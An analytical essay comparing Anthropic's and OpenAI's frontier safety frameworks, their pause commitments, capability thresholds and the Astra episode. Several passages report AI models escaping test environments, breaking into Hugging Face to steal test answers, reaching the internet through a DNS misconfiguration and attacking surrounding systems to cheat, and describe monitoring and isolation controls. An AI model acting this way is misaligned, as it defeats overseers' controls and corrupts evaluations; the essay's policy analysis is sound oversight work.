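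Another passage is less strict about temporary lapses than version 2.2 was. When a Risk Report describes a safeguard, Anthropic must either keep to the description or track and report noteworthy deviations. It should also make a strong attempt to ensure that changes do not significantly increase risk, but only for "ongoing (as opposed to temporary) changes". If Anthropic switched off a classifier for two weeks of repairs, it would have to report any noteworthy deviation, but the passage sets no limit on the extra risk during those two weeks. Version 2.2 required temporary measures to provide the same level of assurance as the standard safeguards.

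Anthropic's current policy sets one deadline that starts when the company discovers a more dangerous model. If Anthropic determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than any it has publicly analysed, it must publish an analysis of that model within 30 days. It can meet this deadline without adding a safeguard.

The policy also has no rule for what happens if Anthropic fails to do what its own column lists, for example because someone finds a jailbreak that defeats the ASL-3 classifiers. Williams and Freund think it is unclear whether the company would pause even then.

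### The collective-action argument

Anthropic rewrote its policy mainly because the overall risk from AI depends on every developer, while the old policy limited only Anthropic's own contribution to that risk. If one company paused to build safeguards while its rivals carried on without them, the least careful developers would determine how fast AI advances. The company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and to benefit the public, and the world could end up less safe than if it had continued. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation has not yet arisen but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

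Anthropic had hoped its old policy would help solve this problem, because reaching a threshold would give it evidence to persuade governments and other companies to act. But the thresholds proved more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can't argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't prove that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were also ambiguous, partly because more powerful models appear before such a study ends.

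Anthropic adds that government action has been slow, with American policy shifting towards competitiveness and growth, and that a single company might be unable to build the safeguards for higher levels. It could have defined those levels loosely enough to comply easily, but it rejected this option because that would have undermined the policy's purpose.

The argument is strongest for safeguards that one company can't achieve alone, such as defences against the most capable intelligence services, where a promise to wait could mean stopping for years. The argument is much weaker when the gap is a few weeks or months. A company that pauses for six weeks to finish a classifier will lose some revenue, but it's unlikely to lose its place among the leading developers.

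Anthropic also has to assume that its presence at the frontier does more good than harm. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a leading company can lead others to copy its responsible practices, because job candidates choose employers partly for those practices. He concedes in the same passage that "being ahead also accelerates the field". If that acceleration does more harm than the example does good, falling behind would be less harmful than Anthropic's argument assumes.

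### The critics' case and GovAI's assessment

Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first, mainly because Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause. Such a commitment discourages launching a model without safeguards, since journalists and regulators can point to the broken promise. A pause would also have been a credible sign that Anthropic considered the danger serious. Williams and Freund doubt that a Risk Report would get the same reaction, even if it concluded that the risk was unacceptably high but justified deployment anyway.

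They are less worried about this than other critics, because they never expected Anthropic to pause and because the footnote about rivals had always made the promise conditional. These are good reasons to think the loss is small, but even a doubtful promise can be useful. Employees could have quoted it when arguing about a launch, and the company would at least have had to explain why it was invoking the exception.

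Other critics complain that Anthropic made the promise appear more binding than it was. Karnofsky has said the biggest change in version 3 is the move away from "implied unilateral commitments" to pause, but some people think he understates how strong the commitment was. Williams and Freund accept that many readers took the commitment as binding and that Anthropic failed to correct them. They think the company can regain trust only by following the new policy.

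They also fear that other developers will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks without adopting Risk Reports or roadmaps. They note that the collective-action argument is really an argument for regulation, and they thought Anthropic was doing less to support regulation than its own reasoning implied. In his November essay, Amodei partly answers this criticism by outlining a law that would require testing and audits, place evaluators inside the companies and limit the speed of AI self-improvement.

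Williams and Freund defend the rewrite by comparing Anthropic's three options. It could have kept the promise and paused, which it believed would have left it unable to do safety research. It could have kept the promise but relied on the exception, which would have tempted it to argue that its own models added little risk. They prefer the third option, dropping the promise and saying why, because they think honesty about constraints is better than a commitment the company won't follow. They add that Anthropic kept all its existing safeguards.

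However, Anthropic could have promised to pause for a limited time, say up to three months, while it finished safeguards it knew how to build. This would have covered most gaps of the ASL-3 type without committing the company to wait indefinitely for something impossible. Williams and Freund think Anthropic could have promised more things unconditionally, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before deploying very capable models.

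### The threshold for AI research

Version 3.0 merged two older thresholds for AI research into one, which a model would reach if it could compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into a single year. Anthropic reworded the threshold in April and again in July. In version 3.4, the company can meet it in two ways.

The first is that its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, defined as within a factor of five. The second is a "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress. Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and at twice the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that automation, rather than more staff or computing power, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, so that the trend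 seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold in a normal year, for a combined ninefold improvement (3 × 3). A second normal year multiplies this by nine again, so a company progressing at double the rate would improve 81-fold in one year. An 18-fold improvement would be only about 1.3 years' progress, even though 18 is twice nine.

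Anthropic also warns that doubling researchers' productivity doesn't necessarily double the rate of progress. In figures from later in the year, Anthropic employees who used its most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, but the measured rate of progress had risen only about 1.9 times.

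In the July revision, Anthropic decided that AI does not meet the threshold if it only makes up for a slowdown from other causes. For example, if progress would have slowed to half its usual rate without AI, and AI tools bring it back to normal, the company moves twice as fast as it otherwise would, but no faster than before. Anthropic excluded this case because other factors might continue to cancel out the help from AI. This is a reasonable way to identify runaway self-improvement, but it also means that Anthropic could hand over most of its research to AI without meeting this part of the threshold, provided that something else was slowing it down.

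### How Anthropic came to declare the threshold met

METR (2026) had already criticized Anthropic's assessments of its own acceleration. In May, it reviewed the research section of the first Risk Report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey about the use of its models, which METR thought provided little evidence because of the small sample and the way Anthropic had framed the questions. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could accelerate research substantially before fully automating it.

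In the public version of its August Risk Report, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, but less than twofold. Zinner reports that Anthropic was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the faster progress of 2025, though it believed AI had become a key factor in sustaining it. This matters because a period of fast progress that AI did little to cause raises the baseline that later progress has to double.

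Anthropic was less certain in the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two, and that Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR, which had access to this version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures for one of Anthropic's leading indicators. In Anthropic's example, that would mean a 76-fold improvement in a year instead of 81-fold.

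METR suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two". According to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR concluded that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration. "Less than two" accurately described the central estimate, but a reader would naturally have concluded that Anthropic was comfortably below the threshold, when the company thought it might have passed it.

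METR did not claim that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, the date the review refers to. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. The uncertainty was far larger than the difference between 1.97 and 2. METR estimated, according to the Indian Express, that Anthropic's models had improved at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). It based this on benchmark scores, including those of unreleased models. The blogger thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the estimate had been about 1.7 without the newest internal models.

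The second part of the test, whether AI caused the acceleration, is even harder to check. METR spent about 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data and interviewing staff, and ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. The podcast host Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR's best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. But METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies accelerate.

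METR published both documents on 5 November. A day later, Cotra (2026) argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but was writing personally, had not worked on the assessment and had not seen the unredacted version.

Zinner traces how Anthropic's prospectus changed as the company prepared to sell shares to the public. In the first version, filed on 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had occurred. On 2 November, it added that this had already happened to it, and warned that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it announced that it had met the threshold. It cited its general pace of progress and what "we expect from future models", not the observed performance of current ones. It also removed a sentence saying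 that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

Anthropic judged in its system card of 9 November that Claude Mythos 5.2 had probably not met the threshold, and added that the model did not seem close to replacing the company's researchers. The determination of 10 November therefore depends on the second route, dramatic acceleration, and on the word "expect".

Counting expectations makes sense because benchmark scores show how fast research was going when a company built its latest models, so a company that waits for those scores to confirm a doubling will act late. But outsiders can't easily check a forecast. METR lists forecasts for future models among the material it could not share, and the filing does not say which models Anthropic has in mind, how much acceleration it expects from them, or when.

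It is also hard to tell what the policy requires after a determination about future models. Anthropic must get external review when a heavily redacted Risk Report covers a highly capable model, or when the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees separate from Anthropic's management, requests it. It is unclear whether the first condition applies, because Anthropic declared the threshold met without saying that any existing model crossed it. Appendix A also covers some future models, since its first scenario includes a highly capable model that Anthropic "will imminently develop". If the expected models are that close, Anthropic must consider whether it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. There is little such evidence, because METR's assessment covered only Anthropic and most research happens inside the companies. In the filing, Anthropic said it was still evaluating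 the implications of meeting the threshold.

### The safeguards planned and those in place

In its own column for the AI research threshold, Anthropic lists projects it plans to carry out. It will complete "moonshot" security research to find ways of keeping out the best-resourced attackers. It will keep logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for security threats, suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems, and training that departs from the published principles for its models. It will assess its models' behaviour systematically, partly by examining their internal workings. Its red team is to become better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in its bug bounty programmes combined. It will publish Risk Reports on all of this, with external review.

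Anthropic writes only that it "will" take these steps, not that it must finish them before it reaches the threshold or stop if it hasn't. Leaving them unfinished is therefore not clearly a breach. Rodriguez describes them as steps that Anthropic planned to have taken by the time it reached the threshold, which is the natural way to read a table that matches thresholds with safeguards.

Some of the work was under way by August, when Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) described automated monitoring of internal use, including during training and evaluations, as well as security for model weights, reviews of code changes and classifiers that can block actions inside the company. Anthropic thought its models were very unlikely to have severe and pervasive misaligned goals that it had failed to detect. If they did, it thought its safeguards were only "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophic harm.

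The industry recommendation for this threshold is much more demanding. A developer should make a strong case that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own, and that even states could not exploit or steal them to cause one. The protections should also hold against insiders with the highest level of access, including the chief executive. AI systems may be doing much of the safety analysis by then, so Anthropic recommends thorough checks on whether they have manipulated the evidence. Its own August report included Claude's review of the sabotage assessment. That review could be useful as a second opinion, but it is also the kind of evidence that would need such checks.

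External review was partly in place. METR examined the research section with extensive access to internal data. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the sabotage section for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, but described their review as relatively lightweight and based only on the internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of their review, though it made no redactions. Such a veto would not fit the policy's rules for compulsory reviews, which require reviewers to protect confidential information but otherwise let them publish what they like.

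Security seems to have needed the most work. On 30 November, Amodei said Anthropic had recently found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The number is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the issues were, but it suggests that much work remained when Anthropic declared the threshold met.

### The steps of 30 November

McCandlish promised on 5 November to publish an analysis of where Anthropic stood against its policy, along with new safety measures, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Amodei announced a set of measures on 30 November. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its safeguards, and would extend the delay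 if it was not satisfied with its progress by then. It had also postponed the full internal deployment of a frontier model and paused the general release of new ones.

Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve the capabilities of later models. Amodei recommended that the industry wait 60 to 90 days, but he argued that even a short wait stops a model from starting work on its successor immediately, and said that Anthropic might extend its 14 days.

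At Anthropic's current speed, there is a large difference between waiting two weeks and waiting two months. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October, roughly one every month or two. With a 14-day wait, a model completed on 1 September could be used to develop its successors from 15 September. With a wait of 60 to 90 days, it could not be used until the end of October at the earliest or the end of November at the latest, and by then the next model might already be complete. Anthropic could presumably keep using older models in the meantime, so even the longer wait would slow development without stopping it.

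Amodei said the delay in pre-training was proactive, not a response to a safety or security incident. He presented the measures as voluntary first steps towards the legislation he was proposing, and version 3.4 supports that description.

| Step | Did version 3.4 require it? |
|---|---|
| Delaying pre-training by at least six weeks | No, unless one of the two delay commitments in Appendix A applied |
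| Postponing full internal deployment of a frontier model | No, with the same exception |
| Pausing general release of new frontier models | No, with the same exception |
| Waiting 14 days before using a new model to improve later ones | No, the policy has no waiting period |
| Improving security and monitoring | Yes as a plan for the AI research threshold, but without a deadline |
| Reporting whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold and meets the industry recommendation | Yes, in the next Risk Report |

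Anthropic thus did much of what a strict interim provision would have required, although its policy did not clearly require any of it. This is evidence against the fear that a company will never pause unless it has a duty to. It also weakens the claim that a leading developer can't pause even briefly, since Anthropic delayed its next model in the same month that it sold shares to the public.

But a voluntary pause is easier to abandon than one the policy requires. To amend its policy, Anthropic must consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust, get its board's approval and publish the change. Version 3.4 does not require this for the measures of 30 November, so the company could shorten the 14-day wait or resume general releases without amending the policy. Amodei hopes to formalise the steps over time, but in January Anthropic alone will decide whether its safeguards are good enough to start training,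 and the policy does not define that standard.

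## What must OpenAI do when the safeguards are missing?

Under its framework, OpenAI must stop developing a model that reaches Critical, the higher of the framework's two capability levels, until the company has specified safeguards for that level. The requirement applies whatever competitors are doing, and Anthropic's current policy has no equivalent. In August 2026, when OpenAI could no longer rule out that its model Astra was Critical in cybersecurity, it paused part of its work on the model and continued the rest.

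### High and Critical

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI wants to prevent severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A model reaches the High capability threshold if it significantly increases the danger from existing routes to such harm, and the Critical threshold if it opens an unprecedented route.

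In cybersecurity, a model counts as High if, for example, it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It counts as Critical if it can, without human help, find unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-defended critical systems and write working attacks on them (zero-day exploits). It also counts as Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target given only a general goal.

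OpenAI will not deploy a model with High capability until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risk of severe harm. It may train the model in the meantime if it has suitable security controls. The other safeguards it needs depend on the capability area.

| Area, at High | Security controls | Safeguards against misuse | Safeguards against a misaligned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Yes | Before external deployment | None listed |
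| Cybersecurity | Yes | For external deployment | For large-scale internal deployment |
| AI self-improvement | Yes | None listed | None listed |

OpenAI must delay the release of a High model until its misuse safeguards are ready, but it can keep training the model. If the safeguards fail once the model is public, OpenAI promises to check the evidence and review whether they are sufficient, but it doesn't promise to restrict or withdraw the model in the meantime. In that situation, version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy required Anthropic to substitute equivalent safeguards, and to withdraw the model if those were inadequate.

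A Critical model needs safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk during development too, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. OpenAI also requires additional safeguards during development for models that it forecasts will reach Critical. It promises to start work on safeguards once a model seems likely to cross a threshold, without waiting for a formal decision. This should shorten the interim period, but OpenAI sets no deadline for finishing the work.

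### The instruction to halt

Under its table of thresholds, OpenAI must "halt further development" of a model that is Critical in cybersecurity until it has "specified safeguards and security controls standards that would meet a Critical standard". The entries for the other two areas are the same, except that they omit the word "standards" after "controls". The extra word may be a mistake, but it makes the cybersecurity entry easier to satisfy, because a company can write a security standard faster than it can design the controls.

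Because the halt lasts only until safeguards are "specified", OpenAI can end it by deciding what the safeguards must be, before building any of them. In the earlier example, the developer discovers on 1 May that its model has crossed a threshold, and the safeguards start working on 1 September. If OpenAI finished its specification on 15 May, the halt would last two weeks. For the remaining three and a half months, only the general rule that a Critical model needs sufficient safeguards during development would apply. Read strictly, that rule also forbids development until the safeguards work. But it does not contain the word "halt", and a company could argue that partial safeguards are sufficient for some kinds of training.

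There is a reasonable case for requiring a company only to specify its safeguards before it continues development. Some safeguards, such as training the model to refuse harmful requests, are part of the model itself. A company that had to stop all development until these worked could never finish them, but it can write a specification without changing the model.

Stopping development keeps a dangerous model from becoming more dangerous, but someone could still steal it, and staff could still use it unless "development", which OpenAI does not define, includes internal use. Anthropic's old promise to reduce interim risk was aimed at the danger from the existing model. But it is easier to check whether a company has stopped development than whether a temporary measure is equivalent to the missing safeguard. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy combined the two approaches, at least for security,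 by pausing the training of more capable models while the old ones were under temporary protection.

It is also unclear whether OpenAI must stop developing only the Critical model, its successors as well, or every model of similar ability. If the instruction covers only the one model, OpenAI could stop work on it and start training a better one the next day, though the same instruction would presumably soon apply to the better one.

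Version 2 does not specify safeguards or security controls for Critical models. Its appendix lists illustrative safeguards against misuse and misalignment, and required security practices, but only for High models. OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that it had no Critical models and expected to update the framework before it had one. The halt looks like a placeholder for rules that OpenAI meant to write later, and it would matter only if OpenAI had a Critical model before it wrote them.

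### Testing "sufficiently minimized"

OpenAI uses a procedure, not a number, to decide whether a risk has been "sufficiently" minimised. Its staff first list the plausible ways the model could cause severe harm. For each of these, they choose safeguards, a way to measure how well each safeguard works, and a level of performance that it must reach. They put the results and an estimate of the remaining risk into a Safeguards Report. The Safety Advisory Group then judges whether the safeguards are sufficient, and the leadership's final decision can include "accepting any residual risks".

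Someone has to set a pass mark for every safeguard, which makes the procedure stricter than it may sound. But OpenAI does not say how low the overall probability of severe harm has to be, or over what period, so two careful people could agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether the safeguards were sufficient overall.

OpenAI reported in September 2026 that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of tests for cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The share that got through fell from 41% to 8.5%. But if each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who made ten attempts would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI has other defences, including classifiers and closer monitoring of suspicious accounts, so the true risk could be far lower. The announcement did not give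 the pass mark that OpenAI had set for this safeguard, so readers can't tell whether 91.5% is good enough.

The Safety Advisory Group must also consider the "baseline risk" from other companies' models that have crossed the same threshold. A rival's model without safeguards could therefore lead the group to accept weaker safeguards as sufficient. OpenAI's competitor clause attaches conditions in this situation, but the ordinary assessment does not, so the rival's model could influence the decision without any public acknowledgement.

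### When a rival goes without safeguards

The competitor clause applies if another company develops or releases a High or Critical model without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It may then lower the safeguards it requires in that area, but only if it judges that this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm and publicly acknowledges the change. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other company's and share information to support that claim.

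The last condition is the strongest. Anthropic's footnote in version 2.2 included a similar public acknowledgement but did not require Anthropic to remain safer than the rival. Suppose a competitor releases a model that is Critical in cybersecurity, with weak refusals and no checks on who its customers are. OpenAI could drop some of its own checks, but its protection would still have to be better than the competitor's.

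This prevents companies from each setting weaker safeguards than the last, but every careful company could still lower its safeguards to just above the level of the least careful one. The condition on overall risk may not help much either, because a company can nearly always argue that it doesn't meaningfully add to that risk.

It is doubtful that OpenAI could use the clause to avoid a halt. The clause allows it to adjust "the level of safeguards", but OpenAI must halt when it has not specified any safeguards. OpenAI did not invoke the clause in its three announcements about Astra's safeguards in August and September 2026.

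### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, on 5 February 2026. According to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), it was the first model to pass the thresholds on all three of the company's cybersecurity tests, which cover hacking puzzles, flaws in real web applications and attacks on a simulated network. OpenAI considered passing all three necessary but not sufficient for a High rating. It had no definitive evidence that the model was High, but treated it as High because it could not rule this out. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was less guarded in a post quoted by Fortune (2026), calling it the company's first model that "hits 'high'" for cybersecurity.

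The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies' safety promises, claimed that OpenAI did not appear to have implemented required safeguards against misalignment, such as monitoring the model's actions for deception or sabotage, before it deployed GPT-5.3-Codex. A model that is High in cybersecurity needs these safeguards before large-scale internal deployment, as the table above shows. This requirement applies to use inside the company, not to the public release, so the complaint also depends on how widely OpenAI's staff and systems were using the model.

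Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that OpenAI conceded its wording was "ambiguous", but said it had meant to require the extra safeguards only when High cyber ability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to operate independently over long periods. OpenAI believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. It had no definitive test for autonomy, so it relied on substitute tests and the judgement of internal experts.

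The disputed phrase appears in the framework's description of a risk, which is that an autonomous model with High cyber ability could get past OpenAI's own controls. The next column lists the safeguards, and it requires protection against misalignment without mentioning autonomy. OpenAI's reading makes some sense, since the safeguard is presumably meant to address the risk listed beside it. A separate table also lists a report on misalignment safeguards as a potential response to long-range autonomy.

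The appendix undermines this reading, however. It lists five kinds of argument that can satisfy the misalignment requirement, and one is that the model cannot act autonomously. A lack of autonomy is therefore a way to meet the requirement, not a reason to skip it, and the company has to support the claim with evidence. OpenAI suggests tests showing that the model "cannot act autonomously as described in the threat model". Its spokesperson said only that GPT-5.3-Codex "did not demonstrate" long-range autonomy. The company gave the model the benefit of the doubt on autonomy, although on hacking it had chosen caution because it could not rule out the ability.

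The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not prove a lack of autonomy, because an earlier and less advanced model already led the world on benchmarks of autonomous work. It added that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, did not find the text ambiguous. The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* later listed the case under "Evading the rules" and claimed there was a pattern of companies setting aside commitments that conflict with releasing a model.

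The argument had legal consequences because California's SB 53, in force since January, requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish and forbids misleading statements about compliance. Violations can cost a company millions of dollars. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied, and the state attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating.

In May OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company complies with laws such as California's and the EU AI Act. The Preparedness Framework also covers practices that go beyond the law, and OpenAI (2026) called it "the foundation" of its approach. But in a future dispute, OpenAI might argue that promises found only in the Preparedness Framework, perhaps including the halt, are voluntary.

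### The Hugging Face breach

In July, critics argued that OpenAI had already reached the point where it had to halt. Two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, had escaped from a test environment through an unknown flaw and broken into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test. In *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*..., Nolan (2026) quotes Calvin, who thought the unreleased model looked "awfully like" a Critical one. He asked whether OpenAI planned to have safeguards of that standard before it went further. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, also thought a plain reading put the models at Critical.

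The first route to Critical, though, requires a model to be able to find unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and Johnston acknowledged that the attack may not have involved the most severe kind, which gives an intruder deep control of an operating system. The second route does not have this requirement. It requires a model to carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given a general goal, and the breach looks closer to that. Whether it qualifies depends on how new the strategy was and how well defended the targets were, and OpenAI has not set a standard for either.

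OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the threshold and pointed to a review in progress. In August it said it had assessed GPT-5.6 Sol as High, but it gave no rating for the unreleased model. It later designated Astra, which took no part in the breach, as its first Critical model, implying that it had not rated the unreleased model Critical.

The breach also weakened OpenAI's position on misalignment safeguards. The models had reportedly operated independently for days, so even on its own reading of February, the company now seemed to need those safeguards. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) later disclosed that its monitoring had focused on internal deployments and the largest training runs, and had missed some runs in which a model could use tools. OpenAI also said that the safeguards on its public products at the time, which were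 stronger than those in its own tests, would probably have prevented the attack.

### Astra, from 7 August to the release

On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused internal activities involving Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, and began monitoring all uses of Astra as an agent, including in training and evaluation. These steps were meant to let development continue safely. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would "slow down" development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required. But the framework requires a halt, and slowing down is not one of the options in the table.

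At this stage, OpenAI could argue from the text that it did not have to halt. The instruction applies to models that have reached the Critical threshold, and OpenAI had not yet determined that Astra had. For models that it only forecasts will become Critical, OpenAI's rule requires additional safeguards, which it was adding. Six months earlier, however, OpenAI had treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High because it could not rule that level out. The same precaution would have required OpenAI to treat Astra as Critical, and to halt unless it had already specified Critical safeguards.

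OpenAI had not published any such specification. Its 7 August announcement listed kinds of control, such as isolated test environments, restricted network access and stronger encryption of the weights, but not the standard they had to meet. The framework does not require OpenAI to publish the specification, so it may have had a fuller version internally. Outsiders could not tell whether OpenAI had met the condition for continuing, which makes the halt harder to check than its wording suggests.

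On 18 August OpenAI added that it had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for good results, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Some training and testing of Astra already met the new requirements and continued, while a "significant number" of other jobs remained paused. OpenAI has described the two-week pause as a response to the Hugging Face breach, so it is not clearly an application of the Critical rule. The company gave no exact dates, so the pause may have begun before it had any concerns about Astra's rating.

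By then OpenAI was closer to having a specification. It said it had "defined and started implementing" stronger security requirements, such as isolating any code that a model writes and ensuring that a single break-in could not open a path to the internet. It also said that detectors inspected the model's internal activity at every step and passed suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging something. For the most serious alerts, staff then had another 30 minutes to establish that the alert was false, and were expected to pause the activity if they couldn't. The monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored, a substantial amount for a company short of chips.

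For security, these requirements could plausibly count as the standards the table calls for. For misalignment, OpenAI was still gathering evidence, and it did not say how much would be enough to resume the largest run. On a strict reading, the specification was therefore incomplete and all of Astra's development should have stopped. OpenAI's approach had a practical advantage over a full stop, since it let safety work move to the new environments first while riskier jobs waited. But the framework puts the specification before further development, and OpenAI continued development while it was still writing the specification.

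OpenAI restarted the largest run on 28 August, four days before it announced the Critical designation. It said the new safety and security requirements were in place by then, although it still held back some smaller experimental runs. The large run was for future versions of Astra, so it was work that could make a Critical model more capable.

On 1 September OpenAI announced that Astra met the threshold. Astra had achieved a perfect score on a benchmark for exploiting known flaws. It had also found new flaws in a well-defended browser and operating system and combined them into working attacks. The August defence based on the policy's wording then no longer applied. If OpenAI had not specified Critical safeguards, it had to halt.

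OpenAI did not discuss the halt in the announcement. It wrote that a Critical model required stronger safeguards during development and before release, and that Astra's safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm for release. It also said those safeguards had to "robustly prevent" attackers from using the model to exploit unknown flaws in critical systems, and to rapidly detect and contain harmful actions by the model itself. The announcement is the nearest thing to a public specification of the Critical standard. It describes goals and some of the methods, but gives no criteria for passing, so readers cannot use it to judge whether another model met the same standard.

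Some of the evidence was encouraging. OpenAI built a test in which a model given a very hard hacking task could cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this 56% of the time, and Astra never did. Since OpenAI modelled the test on the Hugging Face breach, the result mainly shows that OpenAI had corrected a known failure. It is weaker evidence of how Astra would behave in a situation nobody had anticipated.

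Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI would not give a date for the broad release. The rollout began two days later, on 3 September, with the most advanced cyber abilities reserved for a small group of testers. Restricting access fits the framework, which accepts trust in a model's users as one of the arguments against misuse. It does not reduce the danger from a misaligned model during development, for which OpenAI relied on isolation, monitoring and the model's own training.

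The isolation failed on 20 September, 23 days after OpenAI had restarted its largest run under the new requirements. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese report on OpenAI's later account, describes how a research model in training used a misconfiguration in DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses, to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. The new controls were supposed, among other things, to prevent a model from reaching the internet. Still, the incident does not prove that the safeguards were insufficient in OpenAI's sense, because the company's standard is severe harm and limited internet access is far from that.

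The 11-day stop was closer to the halt described in the framework than anything OpenAI did in August, but an incident triggered it rather than a capability threshold. OpenAI seems to have found it easier to stop after a control had visibly failed than when a model became capable enough that its controls might fail.

California has since sued the company. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", and that OpenAI's culture puts growth ahead of safety. OpenAI says it delayed its research at great cost until it could meet higher standards. Both could be partly true, since a company can delay its research and still resume too early. METR may provide independent evidence, because OpenAI has agreed to let it assess alignment and monitoring, with a focus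 on the company's largest reinforcement learning run.

### The promised rewrite

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it would revise the framework to bring its safeguards together across training and deployment. It had expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but Astra reached Critical first. This broke no promise, because OpenAI had described the update as an expectation and not a commitment.

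On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed a different kind of rule, under which developers would need structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, a written argument with evidence that the risks are low enough, of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power. Such a rule would avoid much of the argument over Astra, since OpenAI would have to justify every large run without first deciding whether the model was Critical. But OpenAI called full safety cases an aspiration and its guidelines initial, and said it was still working on a framework to formalize them.

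The 18 November post, *Managing frontier AI risk*, describes OpenAI's current practice at each stage. OpenAI trains frontier models without access to the live internet, behind several layers of isolation. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, the work stops automatically, as 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports. Once a model moves to internal deployment, staff can give it access to the wider internet, the company's code and its internal messages, so OpenAI relies more on the model's alignment and on real-time monitoring.

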